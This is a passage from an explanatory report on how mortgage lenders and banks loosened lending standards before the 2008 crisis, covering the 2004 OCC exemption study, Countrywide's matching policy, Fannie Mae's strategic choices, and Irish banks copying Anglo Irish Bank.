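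But lenders choose which cities to enter. If they chose cities with good prospects, existing lenders there may have loosened their standards because they saw the same prospects. The economists checked whether high denial rates attracted new lenders and found almost no correlation, but they still warn against reading their estimates as cause and effect. In one check, which used migration between cities to isolate changes in loan demand, the link between the number of lenders and denial rates disappeared.

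The emphasis on new lenders also weakened over time. In the abstract of the 2008 draft of *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues wrote that the entry of large new lenders, described in the draft as firms among the country's 20 biggest lenders, had triggered declines in standards. Yet the draft's estimates are identical to those in the 2009 version, which counts new lenders of every size, so they provide no separate evidence about large ones. In the abstract of the 2012 journal article, the same economists emphasise growing demand for loans and do not mention new lenders. They also write that lenders in high-growth areas paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income.

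The evidence on entry therefore suggests a modest association between new competitors and looser standards, mainly among subprime lenders. *Loan Origination Time* (2020), a study of Spanish business loans from 2002 to 2016, gives this some indirect support. It found that in booms banks spent less time on applications, especially from riskier firms, and that the effect was stronger where banks faced more competition. The effect was also stronger at banks with less capital or more applications per branch, so overstretched staff may explain some of the haste.

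### The 2004 exemption of national banks

A stronger test requires some lenders to gain a competitive advantage for reasons unrelated to the local housing market. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, created such a situation on 7 January 2004.

Federal law already restricted the most expensive mortgages, but its thresholds were so high that it covered only about 1% of subprime loans. North Carolina passed a stricter law against predatory lending in 1999, and by January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had similar laws. They targeted practices such as lending regardless of whether the borrower could repay, charging exorbitant fees and adding abusive penalties for early repayment. Ding and colleagues found in 2012 that such laws were associated with 43% fewer early repayment penalties and 40% fewer adjustable-rate loans.

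The OCC's new rule exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from state laws on the terms of credit. Independent mortgage companies and state-chartered banks still had to comply. New Century, the subprime lender whose loans made up the pool described earlier, warned investors in its 2004 annual report that, because of the rule, competitors owned by national banks might be able to "capture market share from us and other lenders".

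Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, used the rule as a natural experiment, which means a real event that happens to sort firms into groups much as an experimenter would. They studied nearly 7 million first mortgages from private securitisation pools, made between 2002 and 2005. About half came from states with predatory lending laws. Their main comparison was:

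effect = (exempt banks after − exempt banks before) − (other lenders after − other lenders before)

Suppose exempt banks put early repayment penalties into 25% of their loans before the rule and 45% afterwards, while the share at other lenders rose from 30% to 35%. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points minus 5, or 15. Subtracting the other lenders' increase removes the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as investors' growing demand for mortgage securities. The economists also compared lenders within the same county and month, so a local housing boom could not produce the result by itself.

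National banks might still have changed faster than other lenders for reasons unrelated to the exemption. For example, they tend to be larger and may respond differently to interest rates. The economists therefore did the same calculation for states without predatory lending laws, where the rule gave national banks no new freedom, and subtracted that result too.

Banks can sometimes change regulators, which would make it harder to separate state banks from national banks. JPMorgan and HSBC moved from state to national supervision in 2004, so the study counts them as national banks throughout.

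### What the exempt banks did with their freedom

The main comparison, between exempt banks and other lenders in states with predatory lending laws, gives these figures:

| Loan term | Change at exempt banks relative to other lenders |
|---|---|
| Penalty for early repayment | +15 percentage points |
| Length of the penalty period | +4 months |
| Penalty period that would have broken state limits on high-cost loans | +10 percentage points |
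| Adjustable interest rate | +11 percentage points |
| Growing balance or large final payment | +4.2 percentage points |
| Interest-only period | −5 percentage points |

Across all the loans, about 32% had an early repayment penalty, so an increase of 15 points is large. (Di Maggio and colleagues write "15% more likely", but their method measures percentage points.)

These penalties make refinancing expensive, and many subprime borrowers were counting on refinancing. Because the borrower cannot easily leave, the lender can offer a low starting rate and expect to earn back the difference later. The state laws did not restrict interest-only loans, so the exemption gave national banks no particular reason to make more of them, which is consistent with the fall in the table.

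Exempt banks also began to lend to riskier people. In the main comparison, their borrowers' credit scores fell by about 41 points relative to other lenders' borrowers. After the economists subtracted the change in states without predatory lending laws, the fall was only about 10 points, so most of the drop had a cause other than the exemption. The increase in early repayment penalties was also smaller in this stricter comparison, but still substantial.

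Banks that had been performing poorly were more likely to use the exemption. Similarly, Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, found that when American states opened their banking markets to more competition, the competition cut banks' profits and the banks responded by taking more risk.

*Preemption Effect* (2010), a separate study of the OCC's rule, found that in states with predatory lending laws, loans that exempt banks made after the rule were more likely to default than their earlier ones. For refinancing loans, default risk often rose more at these banks than at independent mortgage companies that still had to follow the stricter state laws, even though national banks had a better reputation than the independents.

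### How their competitors responded

The January 2004 exemption did not cover the other lenders, but they also began to make riskier loans. They became about 7 percentage points more likely to make adjustable-rate loans, and 4 to 5 points more likely to make interest-only loans or loans that put off repayment of the debt. Di Maggio and colleagues found these changes in counties where national banks had a large share of lending before the exemption, but found no such effect where that share was small.

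Competition could explain why the other lenders' behaviour depended on national banks' share of the local market, since a lender had more customers to lose where that share was larger. If the lenders had simply become more optimistic about housing, there would be no obvious reason for their optimism to depend on that share. The economists measured market shares before the rule, so the lenders' later behaviour could not have affected which counties fell into which group.

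Counties with many national banks may have differed from other counties in ways that themselves loosened lending after 2004. The economists tried to rule this out by matching such counties in states with predatory lending laws to similar counties in states without them, and the result held. They also paired individual loans from exempt banks with loans from other lenders by postcode, date, credit score and other details, and again found that the exempt banks had increased their use of risky terms.

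State law still prevented non-exempt lenders from offering some of the terms that national banks were now using, so they loosened the terms the law did not restrict. The published version of the study, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), explains that these lenders attracted borrowers with low introductory rates on contracts that earned the lender more. State laws limited how lenders could compete on risk but did not stop them.

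In counties with strong competition from national banks, the mortgages that non-exempt lenders made after the rule were 3.5 percentage points more likely to default, mainly because of loans with complex terms. In 2015 the economists called this a "race to the bottom". The phrase does not appear in the title or abstract of the published version, and it goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A race would involve several rounds, with the national banks loosening their standards further in response to their competitors, but the study measures only one round.

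Loan records also show what a lender offered but not why. New Century's warning shows that at least one large lender worried about losing business, and Countrywide, another large lender, had a policy of matching its competitors' terms. For most lenders in the data, researchers can only infer a competitive motive from where and when the lenders changed their standards.

The exemption also cannot explain the start of the subprime boom, which was well under way before 2004. The study covers loans that went into private pools, so it is little evidence about loans that banks kept.

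Competitive banking markets are not necessarily more dangerous. Akins, Li and colleagues point out in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* that deregulation changes the level of competition and disrupts established banks. This can make an industry less stable for a while, even if banks would be safer in a market that had been competitive for a long time. The 2004 rule was a sudden change of this sort, but an unusual one because it legally allowed only one group of competitors to take certain risks.

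### House prices and later defaults

The exemption also affected local economies. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, compared counties within states with predatory lending laws. After 2004, annual lending was 11% to 15% higher in the 10% of counties where national banks were most important than in the 10% where they were least important.

They estimate that 10% more lending raised the yearly growth of house prices by 3.3 percentage points, which added up to about 10% between 2004 and 2006. It also raised employment by about 2% in businesses that depend on local customers. The effects were stronger in counties with more subprime borrowers and in those where houses were expensive relative to incomes. These gains reversed sharply during the bust.

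Rising house prices make it harder to tell whether competition loosened lending standards. If the national banks' lending pushed up prices, other lenders nearby may have loosened their terms because rising prices made risky loans look safer, not because they were losing customers. Di Maggio and colleagues found that the extra defaults remained after they allowed for the size of each loan relative to the current value of the house, but this doesn't show why the lenders changed their terms. Both explanations could be true in the same county.

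The extra lending at first made borrowers look safer. In the counties where national banks were most important, the exemption reduced late payments by about 30% during the boom, then increased them by a similar amount in the recession. Di Maggio and Kermani think easy credit helped struggling households avoid default while prices were rising, but left them more fragile in the downturn. A lender or regulator who looked at late payments in 2005 would have seen little reason to tighten standards in those counties.

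## How US mortgage firms matched their rivals

Lawsuits and official inquiries have made public internal documents from a few large firms, including Countrywide, the country's biggest mortgage lender, and Fannie Mae. Loan records do not show what managers were thinking, so these documents give a much closer view of how managers reacted to their competitors.

### Countrywide's matching policy

In June 2009 the SEC sued Countrywide's former chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, its former president, David Sambol, and its former chief financial officer, Eric Sieracki, for securities fraud. The SEC (2009) alleged that Countrywide had followed a "supermarket" strategy, also called a "matching strategy", to build and maintain its market share. According to the complaint, whenever a competitor offered a product that Countrywide's underwriting guidelines (its written rules on whom to lend to and on what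 terms) did not allow, Countrywide widened the guidelines. The complaint said that Countrywide did this even for loans from lenders that dealt mainly in subprime.

Suppose Countrywide required a credit score of at least 620 for some type of loan, and a competitor accepted 580. A cautious lender would ask whether borrowers with scores between 580 and 620 repay often enough to justify the interest rate. Under a matching policy, Countrywide would lower its minimum to 580 without checking this. A loan officer could still request an exception for a customer with a score of 560.

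The SEC alleged that by the end of 2006 Countrywide's guidelines were wider than ever, and that it was making more and more exceptions to them even though exception loans defaulted more often. In a later court filing, which the Los Angeles Times (2010) quoted, the SEC said that this culture "started at the top" and that Mozilo had often approved loans that broke the company's rules.

Exceptions can be sensible, for example for a borrower with a low credit score and large savings. But if a lender matches a competitor's guidelines and then routinely makes exceptions, its standards become looser than the competitor's. If the competitor also matches, it may then add those exceptions to its own guidelines.

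The executives denied wrongdoing, but not that the guidelines had widened. Their lawyers argued that shareholders had understood this all along, according to HousingWire's *Countrywide CEO says SEC admits investors knew about risky lending*. The claim that Countrywide widened the guidelines by matching competitors depends more on the SEC's account. Paul Muolo, a trade journalist who interviewed Mozilo repeatedly over 20 years, gave it some support when he told the Los Angeles Times that Mozilo had become fixated on competing with subprime lenders such as Ameriquest.

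### What Mozilo wrote about the risk

The Los Angeles Times' *SEC suit accuses Mozilo of fraud* includes extracts from Mozilo's emails that the SEC released. In March 2006 he described subprime loans for the full value of a house as "the most dangerous product in existence" and concluded that staff must never deviate from the guidelines for them. Two weeks later he wrote that he had personally seen a serious lack of compliance and that the loans' quality was getting worse relative to their price.

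That April, Mozilo wrote that he had never seen a more toxic product than the subprime "80/20", which combines a loan for 80% of the house's value with another for the remaining 20%, so the borrower puts down nothing. If the borrower defaults, the smaller loan is repaid only after the larger one. He said some of the borrowers had credit scores below 500, and a few below 400.

In September he wrote that Countrywide had no reliable way to assess the risk of holding option ARMs, loans whose balance can grow, and was "flying blind" on how they would perform if unemployment rose and house prices fell.

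According to the SEC, Mozilo believed that investors were mispricing option ARMs, and he repeatedly urged Countrywide to sell every one it owned. A sale would have passed Countrywide's risk to the buyers, but it would not have reduced the number of such loans being made. In another message, quoted in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, Mozilo noted that option ARMs were a major part of the company's volume and profits.

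Countrywide seems to have kept lending after its chief executive identified the danger. The SEC chose these extracts to prove a case, and the defendants' lawyers suggested that they were out of context, but it is hard to imagine a context in which they describe a product the chief executive thought safe.

### How the Countrywide case ended

The SEC charged the executives with hiding the risk from investors, not with making bad loans. It also charged Mozilo with insider trading over share sales of nearly $140 million. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, said that anyone reading Countrywide's reports would have thought that close to 80% of its 2006 mortgages were prime. Mozilo's lawyer replied that Countrywide had disclosed its loans and underwriting standards well and that the market understood them. He also said that professionals had reviewed and approved the share sales.

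In September 2010 a federal judge, John Walter, refused to dismiss the case. He found genuine factual disputes over whether the executives had misled investors about the wider guidelines and the riskier option loans (GlobeSt, *Former Countrywide Execs to Stand Trial*, 2010). But he said it "remains to be seen" whether the SEC could convince a jury (American Banker, *Mozilo's SEC Trial Set for October*).

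The executives settled the case in October 2010, shortly before trial, without admitting or denying the allegations. The final judgment, published by the SEC, ordered Mozilo to pay a civil penalty of $22.5 million in three instalments.

By then Bank of America had taken over Countrywide, whose shares had fallen from a peak of $45.03 in February 2007 to $4.25 on their last day of trading in June 2008.

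### Fannie Mae's choice in June 2005

Fannie Mae bought or guaranteed mortgages that other firms had made, so its business depended on what lenders chose to sell to it. Countrywide was its largest source of loans. Sambol told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that when Countrywide loosened its criteria, Fannie Mae would not buy the new mortgages. Countrywide began selling a much smaller share of its loans to Fannie Mae.

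Other lenders did the same, because Wall Street banks would buy loans that Fannie Mae turned down. Fannie Mae's share of all new securities backed by mortgages on family homes fell from 45.0% in 2003 to 23.7% in 2006, according to testimony in *Written Statement of Daniel H. Mudd* (Mudd, 2010). Mudd ran the company from late 2004 until the government takeover.

In June 2005 Thomas Lund, Fannie Mae's head of single-family lending, gave his fellow executives a presentation called "Strategic Crossroads". He warned that risk was rising fast for reasons including riskier types of mortgage, borrowers with more debt and a possible housing bubble. He said the company could either "stay the course" or "meet the market where the market is".

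If Fannie Mae kept its existing strategy, it would maintain its credit discipline and preserve its capital, but it would lose revenue, earnings and market share, and its relationships with key customers would suffer. If it followed the market, it would take on new risks it did not know well and might not earn enough to cover the losses. It also lacked Wall Street's ability to structure riskier securities, and some products could get it into trouble with regulators.

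Lund recommended studying whether the change in the market was cyclical or permanent. If it was cyclical, Fannie Mae could keep its standards and win back business when lenders with looser standards got into trouble, but if it was permanent, a company that waited would keep shrinking. Mudd testified that the change had clearly been permanent. Yet by 2008, by his own account, nearly every other investor had fled, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were again the main source of mortgage finance. If Fannie Mae had kept its standards, it would have regained its market about three years after Lund's presentation, but nobody in 2005 could have told its shareholders how long that would take.

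Citibank also advised Fannie Mae. In July 2005 its executives warned Fannie Mae's board that the company was in danger of becoming marginal and could not keep its current strategy. They proposed that it guarantee subprime and Alt-A loans too. Citibank stood to gain from such a change because it was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie Mae. Over the next two years, Citibank increased its sales to Fannie Mae by more than a quarter and more than tripled its sales of interest-only loans.

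### What Fannie Mae bought

Lund told the Commission that the board adopted his recommendation to stay the course for the time being while developing the ability to compete in riskier loans. But internal reports show that Fannie Mae was already buying more of these loans by September 2005. By the end of the year, it had more Alt-A loans, interest-only loans and loans without full documentation. Early in 2006 its chief financial officer, Robert Levin, proposed to "increase our penetration into subprime", and the board approved the plan the following month. The company also bought subprime and Alt-A securities that other firms had put together.

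Mudd called this a "middle course" and testified that there had been no single momentous decision. Purchases of riskier loans rose while the official policy was still to hold back, which supports his account. It also suggests that a decision to keep standards can be hard to carry out when staff are building the capacity to lower them.

*Memorandum for the Record* (Morain, 2010) paraphrases an interview in which Mudd gave the Commission's staff his reasons. He thought market share showed whether Fannie Mae was still relevant to its customers, though it was not his main measure of success. Managers asked whether lenders were going elsewhere because Fannie Mae was expensive and hard to deal with, or because the loans were not worth having. Mudd thought both were true. Fannie Mae could not tell from its loss of share how much of the business was worth winning back.

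Customers pushed too. Mudd recalled lenders telling him that Fannie Mae would have to buy a broader range of loans if it wanted to keep doing business with them. He did not remember a particular conversation with Mozilo that *The New York Times* had reported, but said that customers with so many alternatives had no need to make an explicit threat. The pressure was not all in one direction, however. Some big lenders discouraged Fannie Mae from entering subprime, and Mudd suspected that they feared it would drive down prices. (Federal targets for lending to poorer households also influenced the purchases, though how much is disputed.)

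### How Fannie Mae priced the risk

Fannie Mae's models estimated the guarantee fee that each kind of loan needed to cover its risk, but the company often charged less. For example, if the estimate were 0.5% a year and Fannie Mae charged 0.4%, it would have $100 million less each year to pay for defaults on $100 billion of loans. Todd Hempstead, a senior vice president, told the Commission that the company undercharged to raise its market share.

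Mark Winer, who was responsible for the models, warned that the fees on Alt-A loans were too low. He recalled Levin asking, "Can you show me why you think you're right and everyone else is wrong?" The question was reasonable because Fannie Mae had little data on the new loans, which was also why Mudd considered the modelled fees unreliable. But competitors had little data on them either. Their prices showed what they were willing to charge, and some of them planned to sell the risk.

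In June 2007, Fannie Mae's executives drew up a strategic plan for 2007 to 2011 in which they proposed taking even more credit risk. They acknowledged that the housing market was weakening and that competitors had suffered major failures in riskier loans, but complained that the company was still "remarkably risk-averse". Over the previous ten years, it had earned $44.2 billion and lost only $3.1 billion on bad loans. Banks' average loss rate on home loans was five times Fannie Mae's.

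A low loss rate during a long rise in house prices is weak evidence that a lender has been too cautious, for the same reason that seven good years prove little about a bank. The plan's own figures also gave cause for concern, because a quarter of the ten-year losses had come in 2006 alone. That year's losses were about $775 million, three times the average for the other nine years.

Under the plan, expanding safely depended on a new "Risk Transformation Facility", which would let Fannie Mae divide up credit risk and sell it to investors, as its Wall Street competitors did. Fannie Mae followed those competitors into riskier loans, but Mudd told the Commission's staff that the facility never went into operation and that the company relied mainly on mortgage insurance instead.

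### What Fannie Mae lost

The plan projected adjusted profits of $4.5 billion for 2007, but Fannie Mae reported a net loss of about $2.1 billion that year and one of $58.7 billion in 2008. When the government took over the company in September 2008, its regulator judged that the decisions before 2007 to buy Alt-A and other higher-risk loans were a principal cause of its losses. Mudd said nobody at the regulator had told him this while he was in charge.

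In his defence, Mudd pointed out that Fannie Mae had not accepted everything the market produced. He compared the share of Alt-A loans that had defaulted by August 2008:

| Year of issue | Alt-A loans in private securities | Alt-A loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2.8% | 1.26% |
| 2006 | 3.04% | 1.29% |
| 2007 | 0.99% | 0.41% |

On these figures, Fannie Mae's loans defaulted less than half as often as those of the competitors it was following. But it kept the credit risk on a very large number of loans and held little capital against them. Mudd also argued that no company restricted to American mortgages could have survived a 30% fall in house prices, which is probably right for a company with so little capital. Even so, the riskier loans may have made its losses larger.

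Mudd had reason to present his decisions favourably. The SEC accused him of making misleading statements about how many subprime loans Fannie Mae had. The Race to the Bottom's *SEC v. Mudd* (2016) reports that a court refused in February 2016 to decide the case in his favour without a trial. The two sides settled later that year. His market share figures fit the other evidence, but his description of Fannie Mae's standards as high deserves more caution.

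### Prince's remark about dancing

Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, made the most famous comment on competition before the crisis. In July 2007 he said that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He was talking about leveraged loans, though people often quote him as if he meant subprime mortgages. Banks make leveraged loans to companies that already have a lot of debt or are about to take it on, often because a private equity firm is buying them.

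A bank would arrange a loan for a private equity buyout and sell most of it to other banks and investors. As the number of buyers for these loans grew, banks loosened the terms and lowered interest rates. Some borrowers could postpone interest payments by issuing more debt. Others got "covenant-lite" loans, without the usual promises to limit further borrowing and keep a minimum amount of cash. Private equity firms could shop around, so a bank that insisted on the old terms risked losing the deal to a rival.

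Prince later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that private equity firms had been driving very hard bargains and that no single bank could credibly withdraw from the business. He said he had therefore suggested that regulators tighten lending standards for all the banks. This explanation is flattering and came after the crisis, but he had already warned in his original remark about what would happen when the music stopped, so he did not simply invent his doubts afterwards.

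Citigroup was still expanding this business when Prince spoke. That summer, investors stopped buying the loans, and the banks had to keep many of the loans they had promised to make. The remark is good evidence that a chief executive can expect trouble and still feel unable to stop, but it doesn't show what Prince knew about Citigroup's mortgage securities.

### Investment banks that wanted to catch up

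UBS, a Swiss bank, expanded in mortgage securities after comparing itself with its competitors. In an April 2008 report, it told shareholders that consultants had found gaps in its bond business, including in subprime, and advised it to close them. Their review did not cover how much risk the bank could bear. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on the American mortgage market in 2007, much of it on the top slices of CDOs, which it had treated as safe.

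Bear Stearns led in securities backed by home loans but ranked in the bottom half for those backed by commercial property. According to the Commission, it was racing to catch up, and it more than doubled its commercial property lending.

Lehman Brothers is a less clear case of copying. In 2006 its managers decided to take more risk and to keep more of the kinds of assets they had previously sold. They continued buying after the housing market weakened, and called this a "countercyclical growth strategy". Lehman had expanded successfully in earlier downturns. A bank that deliberately buys in a falling market is following its own judgment, even if it hopes to overtake its rivals.

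### What the firms could see

The firms copied different things, and they had different information about the risk:

| Firm | What it copied | What it could observe | What its managers knew about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide | Competitors' loans, product by product | Competitors' terms and the early performance of its own loans | Mozilo thought some of the loans toxic and could not assess others |
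| Fannie Mae | The kinds of loan that Wall Street was buying | Its falling market share and its customers' complaints | Lund had listed the dangers, but there was too little data to price them |
| Citigroup, in buyout lending | Looser terms for companies with heavy debts | The terms that private equity firms demanded | Prince expected trouble once investors stopped buying |
| UBS | A line of business | Its position relative to competitors | Managers treated the top slices of CDOs as safe |

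Mortgage firms could see their competitors' terms, volumes and market shares, but not how much those competitors would eventually lose. While the boom lasted, this information made firms with looser lending standards look successful.

Better information about the risk might have stopped UBS. It is less likely to have stopped Countrywide or Citigroup, whose chief executives had already voiced serious doubts and continued anyway. Fannie Mae was in between. Its executives could name the risks but had no convincing estimate of their size, so competitors' behaviour strongly influenced their decisions.

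### Why the loosest lender sets the terms

A firm that copies the average competitor ends up with average standards. A firm that matches every competitor ends up with the loosest standard on offer for each product:

matching firm's standard for a product = the lowest standard at any competitor

Even a tiny lender can set this minimum. Suppose the right credit score limit for some loan is 620, and lenders' honest estimates of it are normally distributed around that score with a standard deviation of 30 points. With ten such lenders, the average limit will be close to 620, but the lowest will typically be about 574. With 50 lenders, the lowest will be about 553. A matching firm therefore adopts the limit of whichever lender has underestimated the risk the most, and its standards get looser as the number of competitors grows.

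Matching can also produce loans that no competitor would make. Take three lenders, each of which is loose in one respect and stricter in the others:

| Lender | Lowest credit score | Smallest down payment | Proof of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 10% | None |
| B | 660 | 0% | Full |
| C | 560 | 20% | Full |
| A firm that matches each term separately | 560 | 0% | None |

A firm that matches only complete loans will offer the same three loans as its competitors, which already makes it looser overall than any one of them. But if it matches each term separately, it will lend to somebody with a credit score of 560, no down payment and no proof of income, whom all three competitors would reject. The SEC's complaint mostly describes the matching of complete loans. But Khuzami also alleged that Countrywide had "layered risk factor upon risk factor", combining low scores, little documentation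 and little or no equity in the same loans.

Loan terms that are reasonable for a competitor can also be dangerous for a firm that copies them. The competitor may charge more for the loan, know its borrowers better or sell the loan within weeks. A firm that matches the terms but keeps the credit risk, as Fannie Mae did on the loans it guaranteed, is exposed to defaults for longer than a competitor that sells its loans.

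Finally, a matching policy makes it easy to loosen standards and hard to tighten them. Suppose a small lender introduces a loan with no down payment, two large lenders match it, and the small lender then goes bankrupt. Each large lender still sees the other offering the loan, so neither has a reason under its policy to withdraw it. Both will keep making the loan until one abandons the policy, a regulator intervenes or investors stop buying such loans.

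## How Irish banks copied Anglo Irish Bank

After the crisis, an official Irish inquiry concluded that several of the country's banks had copied their rivals and, above all, had tried to match the profits of Anglo Irish Bank. The American evidence on copying comes mostly from lawsuits and a few executives' accounts, whereas the Irish inquiry examined six banks that the state had guaranteed in September 2008, including one that copied relatively little.

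The government gave the job to Peter Nyberg, a retired Finnish official who had worked on Finland's banking crisis in the early 1990s. In six months, he and his staff gathered about 200,000 documents and interviewed about 120 people. Their report, *Misjudging Risk* (Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland, 2011), names no individuals, partly because Nyberg thought people would speak more freely that way.

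### What made Anglo look successful

Anglo lent almost entirely to businesses, and mostly against commercial property. Its loans were not cheap, but it approved them quickly, which mattered to developers bidding against each other for a site. It rarely refused its best customers. According to Nyberg's commission, its attitude to a weak application was that "there is a 'yes' in there somewhere".

Anglo's loans grew about 32% a year, from €23.7 billion in September 2004 to €72.2 billion four years later. Its profit after tax rose more than ninefold between 2000 and 2007, and its stock market value rose from €0.6 billion to a peak of €13.3 billion. In its 2007 annual report, Anglo reported its 22nd consecutive year of earnings growth.

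This growth depended on a few customers. In May 2008, 20 customers and their related businesses accounted for about half of Anglo's €41.7 billion Irish loan book. Many had personally guaranteed their loans, but their wealth often consisted of other property that they had already pledged to Anglo, so a fall in property prices would reduce the value of both the collateral and the guarantees. About half of the 1,047 loans that Anglo's credit committee approved in the first quarter of 2006 were exceptions to the bank's written credit policy.

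Investors, analysts, consultants, rating agencies and journalists nevertheless held Anglo up as a model. For most of 2003 to 2008, investors paid more for each euro of Anglo's earnings than for each euro earned by the other listed Irish banks. As late as 2007, a consultancy told a seminar at Allied Irish Banks (AIB), one of the country's two largest banks, that Anglo was an example to aspire to.

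Accounting rules also inflated the profits that rivals were trying to match. From 2005, banks could set money aside for bad loans only when they had objective evidence of a loss. If the six banks had kept provisions at the same percentage of loans as in 2000, they would have held €5.3 billion against losses at the end of 2007 instead of €1.8 billion.

### How the other banks followed

The pressure on the two large Irish banks, AIB and Bank of Ireland, began in 1999, when Bank of Scotland started offering cheaper mortgages in Ireland and profit margins fell. Both Irish banks wanted to stay independent, and their managers believed that a high share price would protect them from a takeover. To keep the share price up, they needed fast-growing earnings. Commercial property could provide these, and Anglo was already showing how much a bank could earn from it.

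For *Why Do Intelligent and Experienced Boards Make Poor Decisions?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Exeter, Abrahams (2015) interviewed 20 people, including five from Anglo, eight from its competitors, and Nyberg. A senior AIB executive confirmed that the bank had set up a team to win back customers from Anglo. Another said that comparison with Anglo was unavoidable because it served the same customers in the same country, so AIB could not blame a weaker economy for its slower growth.

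Investors also compared Bank of Ireland with Anglo. A Bank of Ireland executive recalled meeting fund managers in mainland Europe who had sold their shares in the bank because Anglo and AIB had better growth prospects. In 2005 a prominent shareholder proposed, without success, that Bank of Ireland appoint Anglo's chief executive as its governor.

The banks responded by setting ambitious targets for lending or profits. Some boards limited how much their staff could lend in riskier markets, but Nyberg's commission found that others set high targets without really understanding how staff would meet them. Staff met the targets by making exceptions to the credit policy. Some banks then rewrote the policy to allow the exceptions, and staff made further exceptions to the new policy, much as at Countrywide. In 2006 AIB's board let managers approve exceptions of up to €750 million to its policy on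 large loans, up from €250 million. The board would hear about each exception only afterwards.

AIB's internal organisation made matters worse. Its Irish retail division handled many large property loans, although the bank had corporate lending specialists. The division kept the loans because it had targets to meet and transferring them to the specialists would have reduced its profits.

Rising prices allowed all the banks to expand at once. For example, a developer might buy a site for €10 million with a loan of €8 million, and see its value rise to €15 million. A bank that lends up to 80% of a property's value will now lend €12 million against it, and the developer can use the extra €4 million as the down payment on a second site costing €20 million. Without putting in any new money, the developer now owes €28 million on property worth €35 million. If prices then fall by a third, the property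 will be worth about €23 million, which is less than the debt. Loans of this kind made up a significant part of every bank's growth, and the lending pushed prices up further.

The imitators' lending could also make the bolder lenders look safer. Irish Nationwide, a building society that had moved from home loans into property development, often lent developers the whole price of a site, expecting another bank to refinance the loan once the site had planning permission. This worked as long as other banks were eager to lend.

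Customers' deposits could not fund such growth. Between 2002 and 2008, the gap between the six banks' loans to Irish residents and their deposits from Irish residents rose from €26 billion to €129 billion. The banks filled it with wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other banks and professional investors, much of it from abroad. Advisers pointed out the danger, but many of them were also urging the banks to grow. Managers also took comfort that similar banks in Ireland and elsewhere were doing the same.

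### How much AIB and Bank of Ireland changed

Abrahams reproduces figures from the economists Donal Donovan and Antoin Murphy that show how far the two large banks moved into Anglo's business. The amounts are in billions of euros.

| Bank | Commercial property loans, 2003 | Commercial property loans, 2008 | Home loans, 2003 | Home loans, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 18.4 | 74.1 | 0 | 0 |
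| AIB | 11.1 | 47.9 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Bank of Ireland | 6.6 | 35.6 | 30.9 | 60.1 |

Commercial property made up 45% of the combined property lending of Anglo, AIB and Bank of Ireland in 2003 and 63% in 2008. If AIB and Bank of Ireland had each kept their 2003 mix of commercial and home loans, and all three banks had still grown as much as they did, the commercial share would have risen to only 51%. Differences in growth between the banks therefore account for about a third of the increase, and changes in the loan mix at AIB and Bank of Ireland for the other two thirds.

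So the practice spread mainly because existing banks changed what they did. But the calculation cannot show that they changed because of Anglo. Both banks might have moved into commercial property anyway, since prices were rising and the loans looked profitable. Finding out whether Anglo was the reason requires interviews and internal documents.

AIB and Bank of Ireland copied Anglo to different extents. In September 2008, development loans made up almost half of AIB's construction and property lending, compared with about a third of Bank of Ireland's. Development loans are riskier than loans on finished buildings with tenants, because the borrower has no rent to pay the interest with. An AIB executive told Abrahams that his bank had so many development loans because it came late to the market and took the business that was still available.

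### What it cost

In 2010 a new state agency, the National Asset Management Agency, began buying property loans from five of the six banks for less than face value. The discounts roughly measure how bad the loans were. These figures, from Nyberg's commission, cover purchases up to the end of 2010.

| Bank | Face value of loans (€ billion) | Discount | Bank's loss (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 34.0 | 62% | 21.1 |
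| AIB | 19.6 | 54% | 10.7 |
| Bank of Ireland | 9.3 | 42% | 3.9 |
| Irish Nationwide | 8.5 | 64% | 5.5 |
| EBS | 0.8 | 60% | 0.5 |

AIB may have been late, but its loans were not as bad as Anglo's. EBS, a building society, decided only in 2005 to expand in property development lending, yet the discount on its loans was almost as large as Anglo's. It had strict caps on this lending but still had significant losses, because it carried out the plan badly and had too few people who knew the business.

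The six banks made €21.1 billion in profits after tax from 2003 to 2008. They lost €29.7 billion in the next two years, although the 2010 figures were still provisional when Nyberg reported. The state eventually put about €64 billion into these banks and later recovered some of that money by selling shares.

### Herding and groupthink

Nyberg used two terms to explain why so many banks made similar mistakes at the same time. He used "herding" to describe banks investing in or lending against the same kinds of assets as other banks without gathering and analysing enough information themselves. Some banks follow others because they assume the others have a clearer view. He used "groupthink" to describe people within a bank adapting to the views of those around them without being truly convinced, so that the group agrees before it has seriously considered the alternatives.

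Herding leads banks to imitate each other. Groupthink can help a practice last once a bank has adopted it, but it can just as easily preserve a policy that no other bank shares. Both differ from competitive selection, which could have made risky loans more common through Anglo's growth alone.

Nyberg's definition of herding covers several motives with different implications. A bank may copy a rival because it fears losing business, even if it thinks the rival is wrong. According to an executive Abrahams interviewed, Bank of Ireland's credit committee disliked mortgages for the full price of a house, but the bank offered them because competitors did. The same executive recalled that in 2008 the bank was advertising mortgages at 0.64 percentage points above a market interest rate while borrowing at a full point above that rate, so it was losing 0.36 points a year on each loan before any other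 costs. When he asked why, he was told that the bank had to keep its market share.

A bank may also copy a rival because it thinks the rival knows something. Suppose each bank's own analysis of a loan market is right two times out of three. A bank that starts with no opinion does its analysis and concludes that lending is unsafe. If it then sees two rivals lending, and believes that each has done its own favourable analysis, the odds are two to one that lending is safe, so it is reasonable for the bank to ignore its own analysis and lend. But a fourth bank will then see three lenders, although only two of them had favourable analyses. If those two were wrong, every bank that follows them will be wrong too.

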